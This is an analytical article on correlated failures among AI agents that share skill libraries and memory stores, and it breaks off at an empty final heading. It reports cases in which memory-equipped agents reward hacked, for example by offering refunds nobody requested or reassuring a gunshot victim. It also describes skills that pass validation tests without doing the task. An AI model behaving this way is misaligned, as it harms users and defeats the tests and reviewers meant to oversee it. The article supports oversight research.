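# Correlated behavior and monoculture risk among AI agents that share a skill library

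## Skill libraries, shared memory and correlated behavior

A skill library is a store of written instructions, sometimes with code attached, that AI agents load when they meet a particular kind of task. Many agents can load from the same library, and in some systems they can also add procedures they have worked out for others to use. Sharing skills this way saves agents a lot of repeated trial and error. But a bad entry can also reach every agent at once, so agents that would have failed at different times and in different ways may fail together. This risk is related to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or a shared component.

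### Agents, skills and lessons

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. It opens files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next action. The trained language model it runs on is its base model, and two agents with different jobs can share a base model.

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, writes each step as a draw from a probability distribution, π(a | I, o, m), with parameters θ. Here a is the next action, I the standing instructions, o the latest observation and m whatever the system has just fetched from memory. The parameters θ are the model's weights, which are set in training and stay fixed while the agent works. I, o and m are in the model's context, which is all the input the model has when it produces its next output. Changing m therefore changes the probabilities of the actions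 without changing the weights.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description. When the agent starts up, its software loads only the name and description of every installed skill into the context. If the model judges that a skill fits the task, it reads the rest of the file and then any other files it needs. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents, with a separate file on filling in forms and a small Python program that extracts a form's fields. Loading in stages keeps the context short. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) puts the description at about 100 tokens (word fragments) and the main text at up to 5,000.

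Calling a tool runs code and returns a result, whereas loading a skill only adds text to the context, and the agent still has to do the work. Song and Wei (2026) point out in *More Skills, Worse Agents?* that a wrong skill therefore adds plausible but incorrect reasoning, which the model treats as authoritative. Nothing signals the mistake, whereas a wrong tool call often produces an error message.

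A lesson is a rule or summary that a model writes from past runs and keeps for later use. Luo and colleagues describe how models derive lessons from the raw record of each run, which contains every observation and action in order. A model can review that record and write a critique or a correction. It can also compare many similar runs and extract a general rule that is far shorter than the records behind it. This compression loses information, which may include the conditions under which the rule was true.

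Skills and lessons are text and code, so people can attach them to any agent without retraining it (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*). Voyager (2023), an early language-model agent with a skill library, played Minecraft and stored the programs that worked. It obtained 3.3 times as many unique items as agents without such a library.

*VeriSkill* (2026) offers a fairly clean test of how much one piece of text can affect agents that run on different base models. The text was a skill for writing programs in Dafny, a language in which a machine checks proofs that the code is correct. The researchers developed the skill with one agent, Codex, then gave it unchanged to several other models in a different agent framework. Every model scored higher with the skill than without it, by between 15.3 and 43.7 percentage points. These gains are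 large, but they do not prove that the models began solving the problems in the same way, since scores can rise together while methods differ.

*SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks with and without skills, provides more direct evidence about method. On some tasks, loading a skill displaced a better strategy that the agent would have used by itself. On one of these, an exam-scheduling problem, the pass rate fell by 7.4 points. The drops were small, but they show agents using the library's approach instead of their own, which would be expected to make them more alike. However, Liu and colleagues caution that two agents can read the same instructions differently, call different tools and recover from errors in different ways.

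### Who else reads the store

The harm a wrong entry can do depends largely on how many agents read it. A private memory holds one user's history and serves only that user's agent, so a wrong lesson there can do damage for months, but only to that user.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users' agents pool their experience. On a web-navigation benchmark, pooling raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over private memory on each of four base models. It helped most when the user's own history contained little relevant experience. The pool excluded personal preferences, because a colleague's coding procedure may be worth borrowing while their naming conventions may not. These gains give people who run fleets of agents a reason to share experience among them.

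Within an organization, an administrator often manages the shared library. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, a skill that an owner uploads is on by default for everyone, though users can switch it off. When an owner approves a new version of a published skill, everyone who uses it gets that version automatically. An organization can also let members publish to the library without human review, in some cases after an automatic scan for malicious content. Such a scan offers little protection against honest mistakes.

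Public marketplaces spread skills even more widely, and a skill there can reach users who have no connection to its author or to each other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists ClawHub, SkillHub, SkillsMP and Skills.sh among these marketplaces. Some research systems, such as Ma, Yang and colleagues' *SkillClaw* (2026), also rewrite shared skills automatically based on users' sessions and send the new versions to every agent.

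### Three reasons for acting alike

Two agents can make the same mistake for several reasons. They may run on the same base model and share its weaknesses, they may have loaded the same faulty skill, or the task may be so confusing that almost any agent would get it wrong. These causes need different fixes, and it is easy to blame the library for a mistake caused by the model or the task.

The base model also affects how often agents make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models agree more in their errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models also agree more. Some analyses do not separate this effect from that of shared text. For instance, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a single number for the errors that agents share because they have the same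 base model and the same prompt. That number is reasonable for predicting how a vote among agents will go, but it does not help in deciding whether to fix a skill or buy a second model.

The task may matter even more. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had language models read transcripts of the card game Hanabi and infer which of two hint conventions each player followed. Three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong about a player 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of this excess came from some players being harder to read than others, which alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Mixing different models removed the part of the excess specific to one model, but not the part due to difficulty. These joint errors occurred without a skill library, so knowing only that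 a group of agents failed together is little evidence about the library they use.

Isolating the effect of shared text requires holding the model and task fixed while varying what the agents read. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, did something close to this with small models and multiple-choice questions. When a model answered every question independently, in twelve separate runs, Ali found no detectable tendency for groups of questions to be right or wrong together. When all the questions in one pass followed the same five worked examples, the tendency was clear. One of the models had been copying the answer letters from the examples. Shared text was therefore enough to correlate errors without changing the base model. Multiple-choice questions cannot show how large the effect is for a modern agent using a proper skill on a long task.

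In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran full agents on paired attempts at software and data tasks, changing only the skill and keeping the model, task, files and test the same. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed with one skill and passed with another or with none. Because they searched specifically for failures, this number is not a rate, but the cases do show that the skill itself can cause an agent to fail.

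Beaumaster and Schrater studied 6,608 human forecasters and found that those with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. In a skill library, a skill that explains how to check a calculation resembles training, while a lesson that states or nearly states the answer resembles a teammate's forecast. If the analogy holds, lessons that give away answers are more dangerous to share than skills that teach methods.

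### A thousand agents

Homogenization is a decrease in the differences between agents' behavior. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measure it partly by how much the variance of scores shrinks when several agents score the same piece of work, see a summary of the discussion, and score it again. Shrinking variance is not necessarily bad, since it also occurs when every agent moves to the right answer.

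Correlated failure is a narrower term. It means that agents' failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent, that is, if one agent's failure gave no information about whether another had failed.

Suppose 1,000 agents each do one job a day, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail on a given day, usually between 4 and 16. A day with no failures happens about once in 23,000 days, and a day when all 1,000 fail will never happen in practice.

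If every failure instead has one shared cause, such as a skill that all 1,000 agents load and whose instructions are wrong on one day in a hundred, all the agents fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. The average is still 10 failures a day, and each agent still fails 1% of the time, so testing the agents one by one would not distinguish this fleet from one whose agents fail independently.

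The difference affects the people who have to fix the failures. If a team can handle 20 failures a day, independent agents would exceed that limit about once every two years. If the failures share a cause, the team has nothing to fix for 99 days and then gets fifty times as many failures as it can handle in a day.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Some failures will come from the library and others from random errors by individual agents. A flaw in the library makes agents fail together only if they encounter its trigger at the same time. If a skill goes wrong only for dates in leap years, and the agents meet such dates on different days, their failures will share a cause but be spread over time, and the damage will build up unnoticed.

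*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates that a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 against rare large losses. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because their large losses seldom coincide. If the 256 agents share a base model, each needs $782. The dollar amounts depend on the paper's assumptions, and the calculation concerns a shared base model rather than a shared skill, but a shared skill would reduce the benefit of having many agents in the same way.

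Correlation can reduce harm as well as increase it, as Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate with two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm follows only when both are wrong, independent errors cause it 4% of the time and fully shared errors 20%. If harm follows when either is wrong, independent errors cause it 36% of the time and fully shared errors 20%. Oversight mostly resembles the first case, because people add a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same point about layered security, which works because its stages fail independently. Two reviewers with the same faulty skill may therefore catch little more than one would.

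### Honest mistakes and strategies that pass the check

A flawed entry in a library can be an ordinary error. In one task from Dong and colleagues' collection, an agent had to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. With one skill loaded, the agent divided net exports by GDP but did not multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. It got the scaling right in the comparison run. Errors of this sort usually come from skills that look appropriate; only 2 of the 125 failures involved a skill that did not belong to the task. If all of the 1,000 agents made this mistake, they would produce 1,000 wrong spreadsheets. But the test caught the error, as would a person who knows roughly how large net exports are, and one edit to the skill fixes it for every agent.

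Other entries satisfy a check without doing the task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents a memory of past actions and the feedback each had received, without changing the agents' weights. In one example, a customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings began to offer refunds that nobody had requested. In another, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The study tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 40 such cases. More than 60% of the time, they chose the action that had received good feedback in the past but led to a bad result.

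The experimenters had written those memories by hand, so the 60% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often such records arise. They saw similar results when they simulated the interactions instead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) then tested 11 newer models, letting the agents fill their memories with their own successful runs, and again found a sharp rise in unsafe behavior. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An agent can do this without intending to deceive. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), the agent extracts whatever accompanied past success and reuses it as a shortcut, and where the score and the real goal differ, the shortcut serves the score.

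A shared strategy that exploits the library's tests is much worse for oversight than a shared arithmetic error. A careful library has a validation test that every new or changed skill must pass. An arithmetic error has a fair chance of failing it. A strategy that exploits the test passes, and may well score higher than an honest strategy that takes longer or sometimes reports failure, so the test can favor the skill it should keep out. Once that skill is in the library, the usual warning signs are misleading. Scores rise, and comparing the 1,000 agents reveals no outlier because they all do the same thing. If the agents that review the work load their criteria for a finished job from the same library, they will approve it too.

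## How a skill reaches many agents

People share skills because good ones help a lot and are hard to produce. *SkillsBench* has evidence for both. It ran each of its 87 tasks three times with human-curated skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of model and agent software. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was much larger in natural science (28.8 points) than in mathematics (9.7).

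The researchers also tested skills written by agents. One agent studied the task and wrote skills for it without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The test used Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each running in its own developer's agent software. For all three, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while the human-curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the second agent never found the new skills, and sometimes the skills contained errors presented as fact.

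The benchmark probably overstates how much a typical public skill helps. Its skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The benchmark may also understate how useful model-written skills can be, because the agents that wrote them had only looked at the task. An agent that can study records of real attempts has more information, and some systems now collect such records from many users at once.

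### A day and a night in SkillClaw

SkillClaw, which Ma and colleagues at Alibaba presented in April 2026, connects many users' agents to one library. People use their agents as usual during the day. For each session, the system records the request, every action, the results and error messages returned, and the final answer. The intermediate steps matter because most faults in a skill are procedural, such as two tool calls in the wrong order, and the final answer seldom reveals them.

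The system then groups the sessions by the skills they used, with a separate group for sessions that used none. If twelve sessions used a skill for summarizing messages and four of them failed, comparing the twelve may show where the skill breaks down. One user's sessions would rarely be enough to show this. Ma and colleagues call the comparison a natural ablation, but it is weaker than an ablation, in which researchers remove a component and see what changes. Here all twelve sessions used the skill, and differences in user, task or environment could explain the four failures.

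A language-model agent called the evolver reads each group and decides whether to refine the skill, create a new one, or change nothing. Its instructions are to consider whether the skill, the agent or the environment caused a failure, to prefer small edits, and to change nothing when in doubt. It keeps the parts of the skill that successful sessions support and edits the parts linked to failures. This protects good procedures from careless rewriting but also preserves bad habits that happened to accompany success.

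The evolver can also rewrite a skill's description without changing its instructions. Agents use the description to decide when to load the skill, so this edit can change how often every agent uses it.

Before releasing an edit, the system runs the old and new versions of the skill on relevant tasks from that day's sessions, using computers that users have left idle. A model then compares how well each version succeeded and how stable it was. If the new version does better, it enters the library and every agent has it the next morning; otherwise the old version stays.

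### The six-day test

Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days on WildClawBench, a set of 60 realistic agent tasks that typically take 15 to 50 steps. They used Qwen3-Max throughout and reported results for four of the benchmark's six categories.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | What the accepted edits did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | Rewrote one message-summarizing skill as ordered steps |
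| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | Added a check that input files exist |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | Added a check of the working folder and its contents |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | Added fallbacks for failed Git uploads and a correct way to copy a repository |

Most of these edits supplied practical details that the agents had lacked. In a smaller test with three custom requests, one round of edits raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had been missing details such as the output path or format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgment, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

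The later gains in the table are doubtful. Search rose from 30.00% to 34.55% on day 4, and safety from 24.00% to 32.00% on day 5, but on the night before each rise the system had only retested that category's skills, without changing them. The safety score had stayed at 24.00% through three nights of accepted edits, so its entire gain appeared in a retest. Those edits may still have helped, but it is impossible to tell from these scores.

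The reporting method makes such gains likely because each day's figure is the best result so far. A lucky retest raises the figure, while an unlucky one leaves it unchanged. If retests of an unchanged library vary around its true score with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of six will average about 6 points above that score.

### Can the library get worse?

Ma and colleagues argue that the deployed library does not degrade over time, because the system accepts only improvements. This would be true if the nightly comparison were always right and later tasks resembled the ones it used. But a worse version can win a short comparison by luck, and an edit that helps with Monday's spreadsheets can do harm on Thursday with a kind of file that nobody opened on Monday.

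A more serious weakness is that the same model, Qwen3-Max, ran the tasks, wrote the edits and judged the results. The skill described earlier led an agent to report percentages 100 times too small. A model that doesn't detect this error while doing the task may well miss it again when it reads the session record as the evolver and when it compares outputs as the judge. The comparison is also relative, so an error in both the old and new versions gives the judge no reason to prefer either. Such an error can pass every stage and reach all the agents by morning.

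The later stages still have some value because a model can catch in review what it missed while working. The experiment did not use a second model as a judge, so it is unknown how often Qwen3-Max did this.

### Patches instead of records

SkillClaw uploads session records to a central server, and these records can contain private web pages or confidential spreadsheets. Federated designs keep the records on the user's side and send only proposed changes. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each user's agent studies its own records and writes a patch. The patch lists files to add, replace or delete, with a one-sentence reason and the attempt's score.

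An agent on the server compares the patches. It keeps a grid with a row for each kind of work and a column for each user, and marks whether that user's agent does the work reliably, is just acquiring the skill, has a skill that fails, or has none. When one user's agent lacks a skill that another user's agent has, the server agent can rewrite that skill to suit the first user's model and software, so every user gets a different library.

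Yang and colleagues tested this with three users on 20 families of tasks. When the users' agents ran on three different base models, sharing raised the average success rate by 5.8 percentage points over agents that learned alone. On five of the families, they also compared the individual libraries with a single version for everyone. The individual libraries did better by 9.8 to 12.2 points, a difference of only four or five tasks out of 41 per user.

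Sharing sometimes removed a mistake. In one capacity-planning task, an agent that had learned alone counted part of the demand twice because its skill gave no formula for splitting the opening total. With shared learning, the success rate of agents using the same model rose from 44.4% to 88.9% across all tasks of that type. In another setup, however, sharing lowered that model's success rate on warehouse audits from 75% to 50%.

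Separate libraries might limit shared failures, but in this design one server agent still writes every library. If it misunderstands a procedure, it can put the same mistake into each one in different words. The agent also cannot check a patch against the session that produced it, because the session stays with the user. Yang and colleagues assume that users are honest and leave defenses against malicious patches to later work.

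*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) manages a single shared skill much as programmers manage code with Git, which tracks changes to files. Each participating user's agent proposes a limited number of edits to named rules and summarizes what it learned. After a filter removes private details, a server agent merges the edits into a candidate version. Each user's system tests the candidate on its own private examples, and the server publishes it only if the combined score is at least as high as the current version's. Administrators can trace each edit to the proposal it came from.

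This test has an advantage over SkillClaw's because its scores come from automatic evaluators rather than a model's opinion of two outputs. With ten users, the shared skill outperformed the users' separately developed skills in all nine combinations of dataset and model, by an average of 4.3 points. However, the combined score can rise while one user's results get worse, and a user with unusual tasks has little influence on the outcome.

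The server also records failures and rejected edits, and the agents check this record before they propose new edits. This keeps them from repeating bad ideas. But if a good idea fails once by chance, the record may discourage every agent from trying it again.

### Public marketplaces

An author publishes a skill, usually in a GitHub repository, a public marketplace lists it, and users install copies. Because no central system sends the skill to everyone, a flaw spreads more slowly than in SkillClaw. Corrections also spread more slowly, so an installed copy can stay out of date long after the author has fixed the original.

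Estimates of the number of public skills run from tens of thousands to two million, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, found 40,285 listings on one marketplace, skills.sh, on February 5, 2026, up from 2,179 twenty days earlier. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub around March. *SkillsBench* added up several sources to get 2,014,000, removing duplicates within each source but not between them. In July, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@SKILLS*, found 56,804 skills in 1,133 GitHub repositories. Their count is lower than the previous two because their search was narrower.

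Many listings are copies. In the skills.sh data, 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitalization and special characters, but unrelated skills can share a name such as "code-review". Holzbauer and colleagues compared the contents instead. About a fifth of the 296,389 skills they downloaded from their four sources were exact copies of skills they already had from another source. Their method would miss a copy with a single word changed.

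Copies of a skill make shared failures harder to foresee, because two companies may believe they use different skills when both have installed the same text under different names. Correcting one listing also leaves the other copies unchanged.

Publication is concentrated too. In the July data, the two largest repositories, which collect skills from many authors, held 21% of the skills, and the fifteen largest held 51%. Most individual publishers are small. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings by 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces and found that the median publisher had one listing in the sample, while the largest had 266. The study deliberately left out the most popular listings, so its sample is a poor guide to the skills with the most users.

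### Installs are closer to exposure

The number of skills listed in a repository is a poor guide to how many agents would be exposed to a flaw, because a repository with thousands of skills may have hardly any users and a single popular skill may be installed on many machines.

Install counts measure a skill's reach better than listing counts do. Ling and colleagues found that web-search skills made up only 1.4% of listings but averaged 1,268 installs each. Infrastructure skills, the largest category at 24% of listings, averaged 114. Multiplying each category's listings by its average gives about 6.2 million installs, of which web search accounts for about 12%. A flaw in a typical web-search skill would reach about eleven times as many installations as a flaw in a typical infrastructure skill. The most popular skills could have far more installs than their category's average.

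Install counts don't show how many agents use a skill. Someone may install a skill and never need it, or install it in several agents, and promotion campaigns can inflate the counts. The counts also omit skills in private company libraries. Of the two marketplaces that Pandey and colleagues studied, ClawHub displays downloads, but the other shows only stars, which measure popularity. None of these studies reports how many agents loaded a particular version of a skill in a given period, which would be the most useful number for estimating shared failures.

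### Choosing from the catalogue

The catalogue of installed skills gives the model only their names and descriptions, so the model can overlook a suitable skill, and the user usually gets no sign that it was available.

Skill authors write descriptions to make agents more likely to load their skills. Yin and colleagues found that some descriptions contain long lists of situations in which the agent should load the skill, and that these took up about twenty times as much text as plain descriptions. One skill from the payments company Stripe listed such situations in roughly 150 words. An agent may therefore load a poor skill with a forceful description ahead of a better one.

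Agents have more trouble choosing the right skill from a large catalogue. Yin and colleagues estimate that an agent can reliably choose among fewer than 100 installed skills. They inferred this limit from research on how well models follow many instructions at once, rather than measuring it. They also work on a product that offers an alternative to installing skills, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

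Song and Wei expanded a library to 202 skills and found that agents performed worse as it grew. They call this effect skill shadowing.

*SkillsBench* provides similar evidence on a much smaller scale. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. The tasks with more skills may have differed in other ways, so the extra skills might not fully explain the smaller gain.

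A crowded catalogue could make shared failures more or less common. Agents with the same base model and catalogue may tend to choose the same skill, including the same wrong one. But if small differences in wording lead them to different skills, a flaw in any one skill will affect fewer of them.

The damage from a flawed skill therefore depends on how many agents have it, how often they choose it and how often the flaw makes a job fail. Suppose 1,000 agents each do one job a day, choose the skill for 30% of jobs, and fail on a tenth of those because of the flaw. That makes 30 failures a day. If someone rewrites the skill's description so that agents choose it for 60% of jobs, and the failure rate stays the same, there will be 60 failures a day, even though the skill's instructions have not changed.

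## Whether shared memory makes agents act alike

A shared library can make agents behave alike only if each agent acts on what it reads. SkillsBench found a few tasks on which a skill displaced an agent's own strategy. Research on agent memory offers more detail because it compares what an agent retrieves with what the agent then does. Most of this research concerns private memories, though, which can make the agents in a group behave less alike.

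### How closely an agent follows its records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studies three agents that keep records of past tasks, each pairing a task with the agent's output. When a new task arrives, the agent's software finds the records with the most similar tasks and adds them to the context as worked examples.

EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. It worked through 2,392 questions, with four memory records in its context for each. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It handled 2,000 driving scenes, with one memory record for each. The CIC-IoT agent identifies the type of attack from measurements of network traffic. It classified 1,200 samples, with three memory records for each. All three agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now far behind the best ones.

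For each new task, the researchers measured how similar it was to the retrieved task (input similarity) and how similar its output was to the retrieved output (output similarity). For hospital questions, they converted each question into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. They used a plagiarism detector to compare code. For network traffic, they averaged the relative differences between the measurements and compared embeddings of the answers. For driving, they scored the similarity of two paths v₁ and v₂ as exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²), which equals 1 for identical paths and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows.

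Output similarity rose with input similarity in all three agents, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. It also appeared when AgentDriver used two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

This correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Similar tasks usually have similar correct answers, so two questions about a patient's last blood test would call for nearly the same code even if the agent had no memory. The plots also use running averages, and two averages that both climb as the memory grows will look closely linked regardless of how the scores relate on individual tasks. For AgentDriver, according to the paper's appendix, the output score compares the planned path with the correct path. If that description is right, the score measures accuracy rather than copying.

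A more convincing test used corrupted records. The researchers added random errors to the paths in AgentDriver's starting memory and stored nothing new. The agent's performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. The model and the tasks had not changed, so the stored paths must have affected the paths the agent planned.

The main experiment compared four rules for what to store. One agent added nothing to its starting memory. Another stored every output. A third stored only outputs that a language model approved. A fourth stored only outputs that agreed closely enough with the known correct answer, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the success rate under each rule, with the final number of records in brackets.

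| What the agent stored | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Every output | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Outputs a model approved | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Outputs close to the correct answer | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

Agents that stored everything scored lower than agents that stored nothing new, by about eight points in driving. Agents that stored only correct outputs scored higher than both, by a wide margin on hospital questions. These results are consistent with agents following good and bad records alike. An agent can copy a mistake, store it, and copy it again later. The model-based check nearly doubled the score on hospital questions but lowered it in driving. Scores on network classification hardly changed under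 any storage rule, so some agents depend on their records much less than others.

Agents did not follow every record. Sometimes a record closely matched the new task, but the agent's output still differed from the one in the record, apparently because the agent relied on its own reasoning. With the strict check in place, the researchers tried deleting records that had repeatedly accompanied poor results and records that the agent rarely retrieved. EHRAgent's score rose from about 39% to 42.88%, and its memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248. If many agents shared a store, such pruning would lead agents with different tasks to retrieve the same record more often, because they would have only a quarter as many to draw on.

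Each agent in this study had its own memory. But if agents tend to follow the closest record, two that retrieve the same record should produce more similar outputs than two that retrieve different ones.

### Narrower answers to open questions

Hospital queries and network attacks have correct answers, so they can't show how much memory narrows an agent's choices when several options would work. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 cases to measure this. Each case starts from a real conversation in which a user expressed a preference, and ends with an open question about the same kind of choice in a different setting. For instance, one user preferred Python for writing small cloud programs. A suitable test question would ask which programming language to use for a different job, where Java or Go might work equally well.

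The researchers mixed each conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones and gave the resulting history to five memory systems: MemoryBank, A-Mem, mem0, MemoryOS and a simple one that retrieves whole past conversations. Six models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, then answered each question ten times with each memory system. Another model grouped the ten answers, putting two together if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other.

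They measured variety with entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. If all ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is 0 bits. An even split between two groups gives 1 bit, and ten different answers give about 3.3 bits.

Entropy was 34.1% lower with memory than without it, averaged over all models and memory systems. For GPT-6-Sol with mem0, it fell from 1.46 bits to 0.67. The share of questions that received ten equivalent answers rose from about 6% without memory to about 34% with it. Across the five memory systems, the reduction in entropy ranged from 21.8% with MemoryOS to 46.7% with mem0.

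When Tan and colleagues put the whole history into the context instead, entropy hardly changed on average, so the memory systems' answers were also 34.7% less varied than answers based on the full history. The preference was available to the model either way, but a memory system picks out a few relevant items. The difference probably arises because a preference mentioned once in dozens of conversations then becomes one of the few things the model reads. A lesson in a skill library is also a short extract from much longer records, so it may narrow an agent's behavior more than the records themselves would.

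Users could not easily restore the variety. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, helped little beyond the normal level of 1.0. Asking for diverse answers also had little effect. Rewording the question ten ways increased variety, but answers with memory remained less varied than answers without it.

Adding unrelated conversations to the history reduced the loss. With A-Mem, GPT-5.6-Luna gave an average of 1.39 fewer distinct answers out of ten when the history had no unrelated conversations, and 0.54 fewer when it had 100. With mem0, the loss fell much less, from 1.24 to 0.93. A large, mixed library might therefore narrow behavior less than a small, focused one, depending on how well its software finds the relevant entry.

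### Two agents and two actions

One agent's answers can become less varied without different agents becoming more alike. For example, if two agents can each reasonably take action X or action Y, one may settle on X and the other on Y.

In a simple example, two agents without memory each pick action X half the time and action Y half the time. If each has a private memory, one from a user who likes X and the other from a user who likes Y, each agent always picks the action its user likes. If they instead share one memory that favors X, both always pick X.

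| Memory | Variety within each agent | Variety between agents | Chance that they act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Different private memories | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| One shared memory | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

The variety between agents is the entropy of their pooled actions minus the average entropy of each agent's own actions. When the two agents have different private memories, one always chooses X and the other always chooses Y. Their pooled actions have 1 bit of entropy and each agent's own actions have none, so the variety between them is 1 bit. Without memory, the pooled entropy is still 1 bit, but each agent chooses X and Y equally often, so its own entropy is also 1 bit and the variety between agents is zero.

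MemBubble measures variety within a single agent, which falls from 1 bit to 0 whether the memories are private or shared. With private memories, thousands of personal assistants could each become more predictable while the advice given across all users stayed as varied as before. Agents that load one shared library don't have separate memories to preserve that variety.

MemBubble does, however, measure how much a shared memory store reduces variety compared with no store. Its ten answers to each question come from one model with one memory, and no answer influences another, so ten identical agents that read the same store and never communicate would produce answers with the same distribution. It does not compare a shared store with ten different stores, because each question came with only one user's history. Its memories also hold users' tastes rather than procedures, and an agent may treat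 a procedure as more binding than a taste.

### Panels that read the same summary

Ganesh and colleagues studied panels of agents that score the same piece of work over five rounds. Between rounds, the system sends every agent the panel's combined scores and comments. This shared information resembles a small shared memory, though it covers only one piece of work and lasts for one discussion.

The researchers call the shrinking variance of scores conformity. They also measured polarization, in which the average score moves toward the nearer end of the scale, and inertia, in which the average changes less with each round.

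For example, suppose four agents give scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first round, and 3, 3, 3 and 4 in the second. The variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.19, which is conformity. The average rises from 3 to 3.25, closer to 5, which is polarization. If the scores stay the same in the third round, the panel also shows inertia.

All three trends appeared in panels that reviewed code, job applications and scientific papers. In most settings the variance fell by about half or more. The average moved by up to half a point in some cases, and it changed less than a fifth as much in the last round as in the first.

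Because a panel that settles on the right score would show the same trends, the researchers looked for harm in the results.

In the coding task, one agent wrote a program, four others reviewed it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and the first agent revised it using their comments. Over 280 security-related tasks, this reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers considered ready to use, some kinds of vulnerability became more common with each round, including one that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors to another site. Several of these became more common with different base models, so separate companies using separate panels of agents could release software with the same weakness. The convergence of scores is harder to interpret here, because the program changes between rounds and reviewers may agree more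 because it has improved.

The hiring task avoids that difficulty because the résumé stays the same. The researchers took 200 pairs of a job description and a résumé and made 40 versions of each pair, varying the applicant's apparent gender and ethnicity. For two rounds, they instructed one of the four evaluators to favor applicants along stereotyped lines, and the other evaluators' scores shifted in the same direction. The bias remained after the researchers removed the instruction, probably because the other evaluators had by then written biased assessments of their own, which the system kept broadcasting. Deleting a bad entry from a shared library could similarly fail to remove its influence if agents had already written its advice into other entries.

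In a simulated peer review, three reviewer agents scored 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, while a fourth agent summarized the discussion and a fifth replied as the author. The gap between the best-scored and worst-scored research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas scored badly with every model. Some areas may have had weaker papers, but that would not explain why the gap grew.

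Mixing base models did not solve these problems. Panels of different models still let certain vulnerabilities grow, passed on the planted bias and widened the gap between research areas. Rerunning the same panel with different random seeds changed individual scores but led to the same failures. The results from mixed panels fit Kim, Garg and colleagues' earlier finding that different models often make the same errors. They also suggest that a company can't count on a second model to keep its agents independent if they all read the same discussion.

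The members of these panels respond to one another, but agents that share a skill library may never exchange a message. The effect of a shared text therefore has to be tested on agents that don't communicate.

### Traders with the same documents

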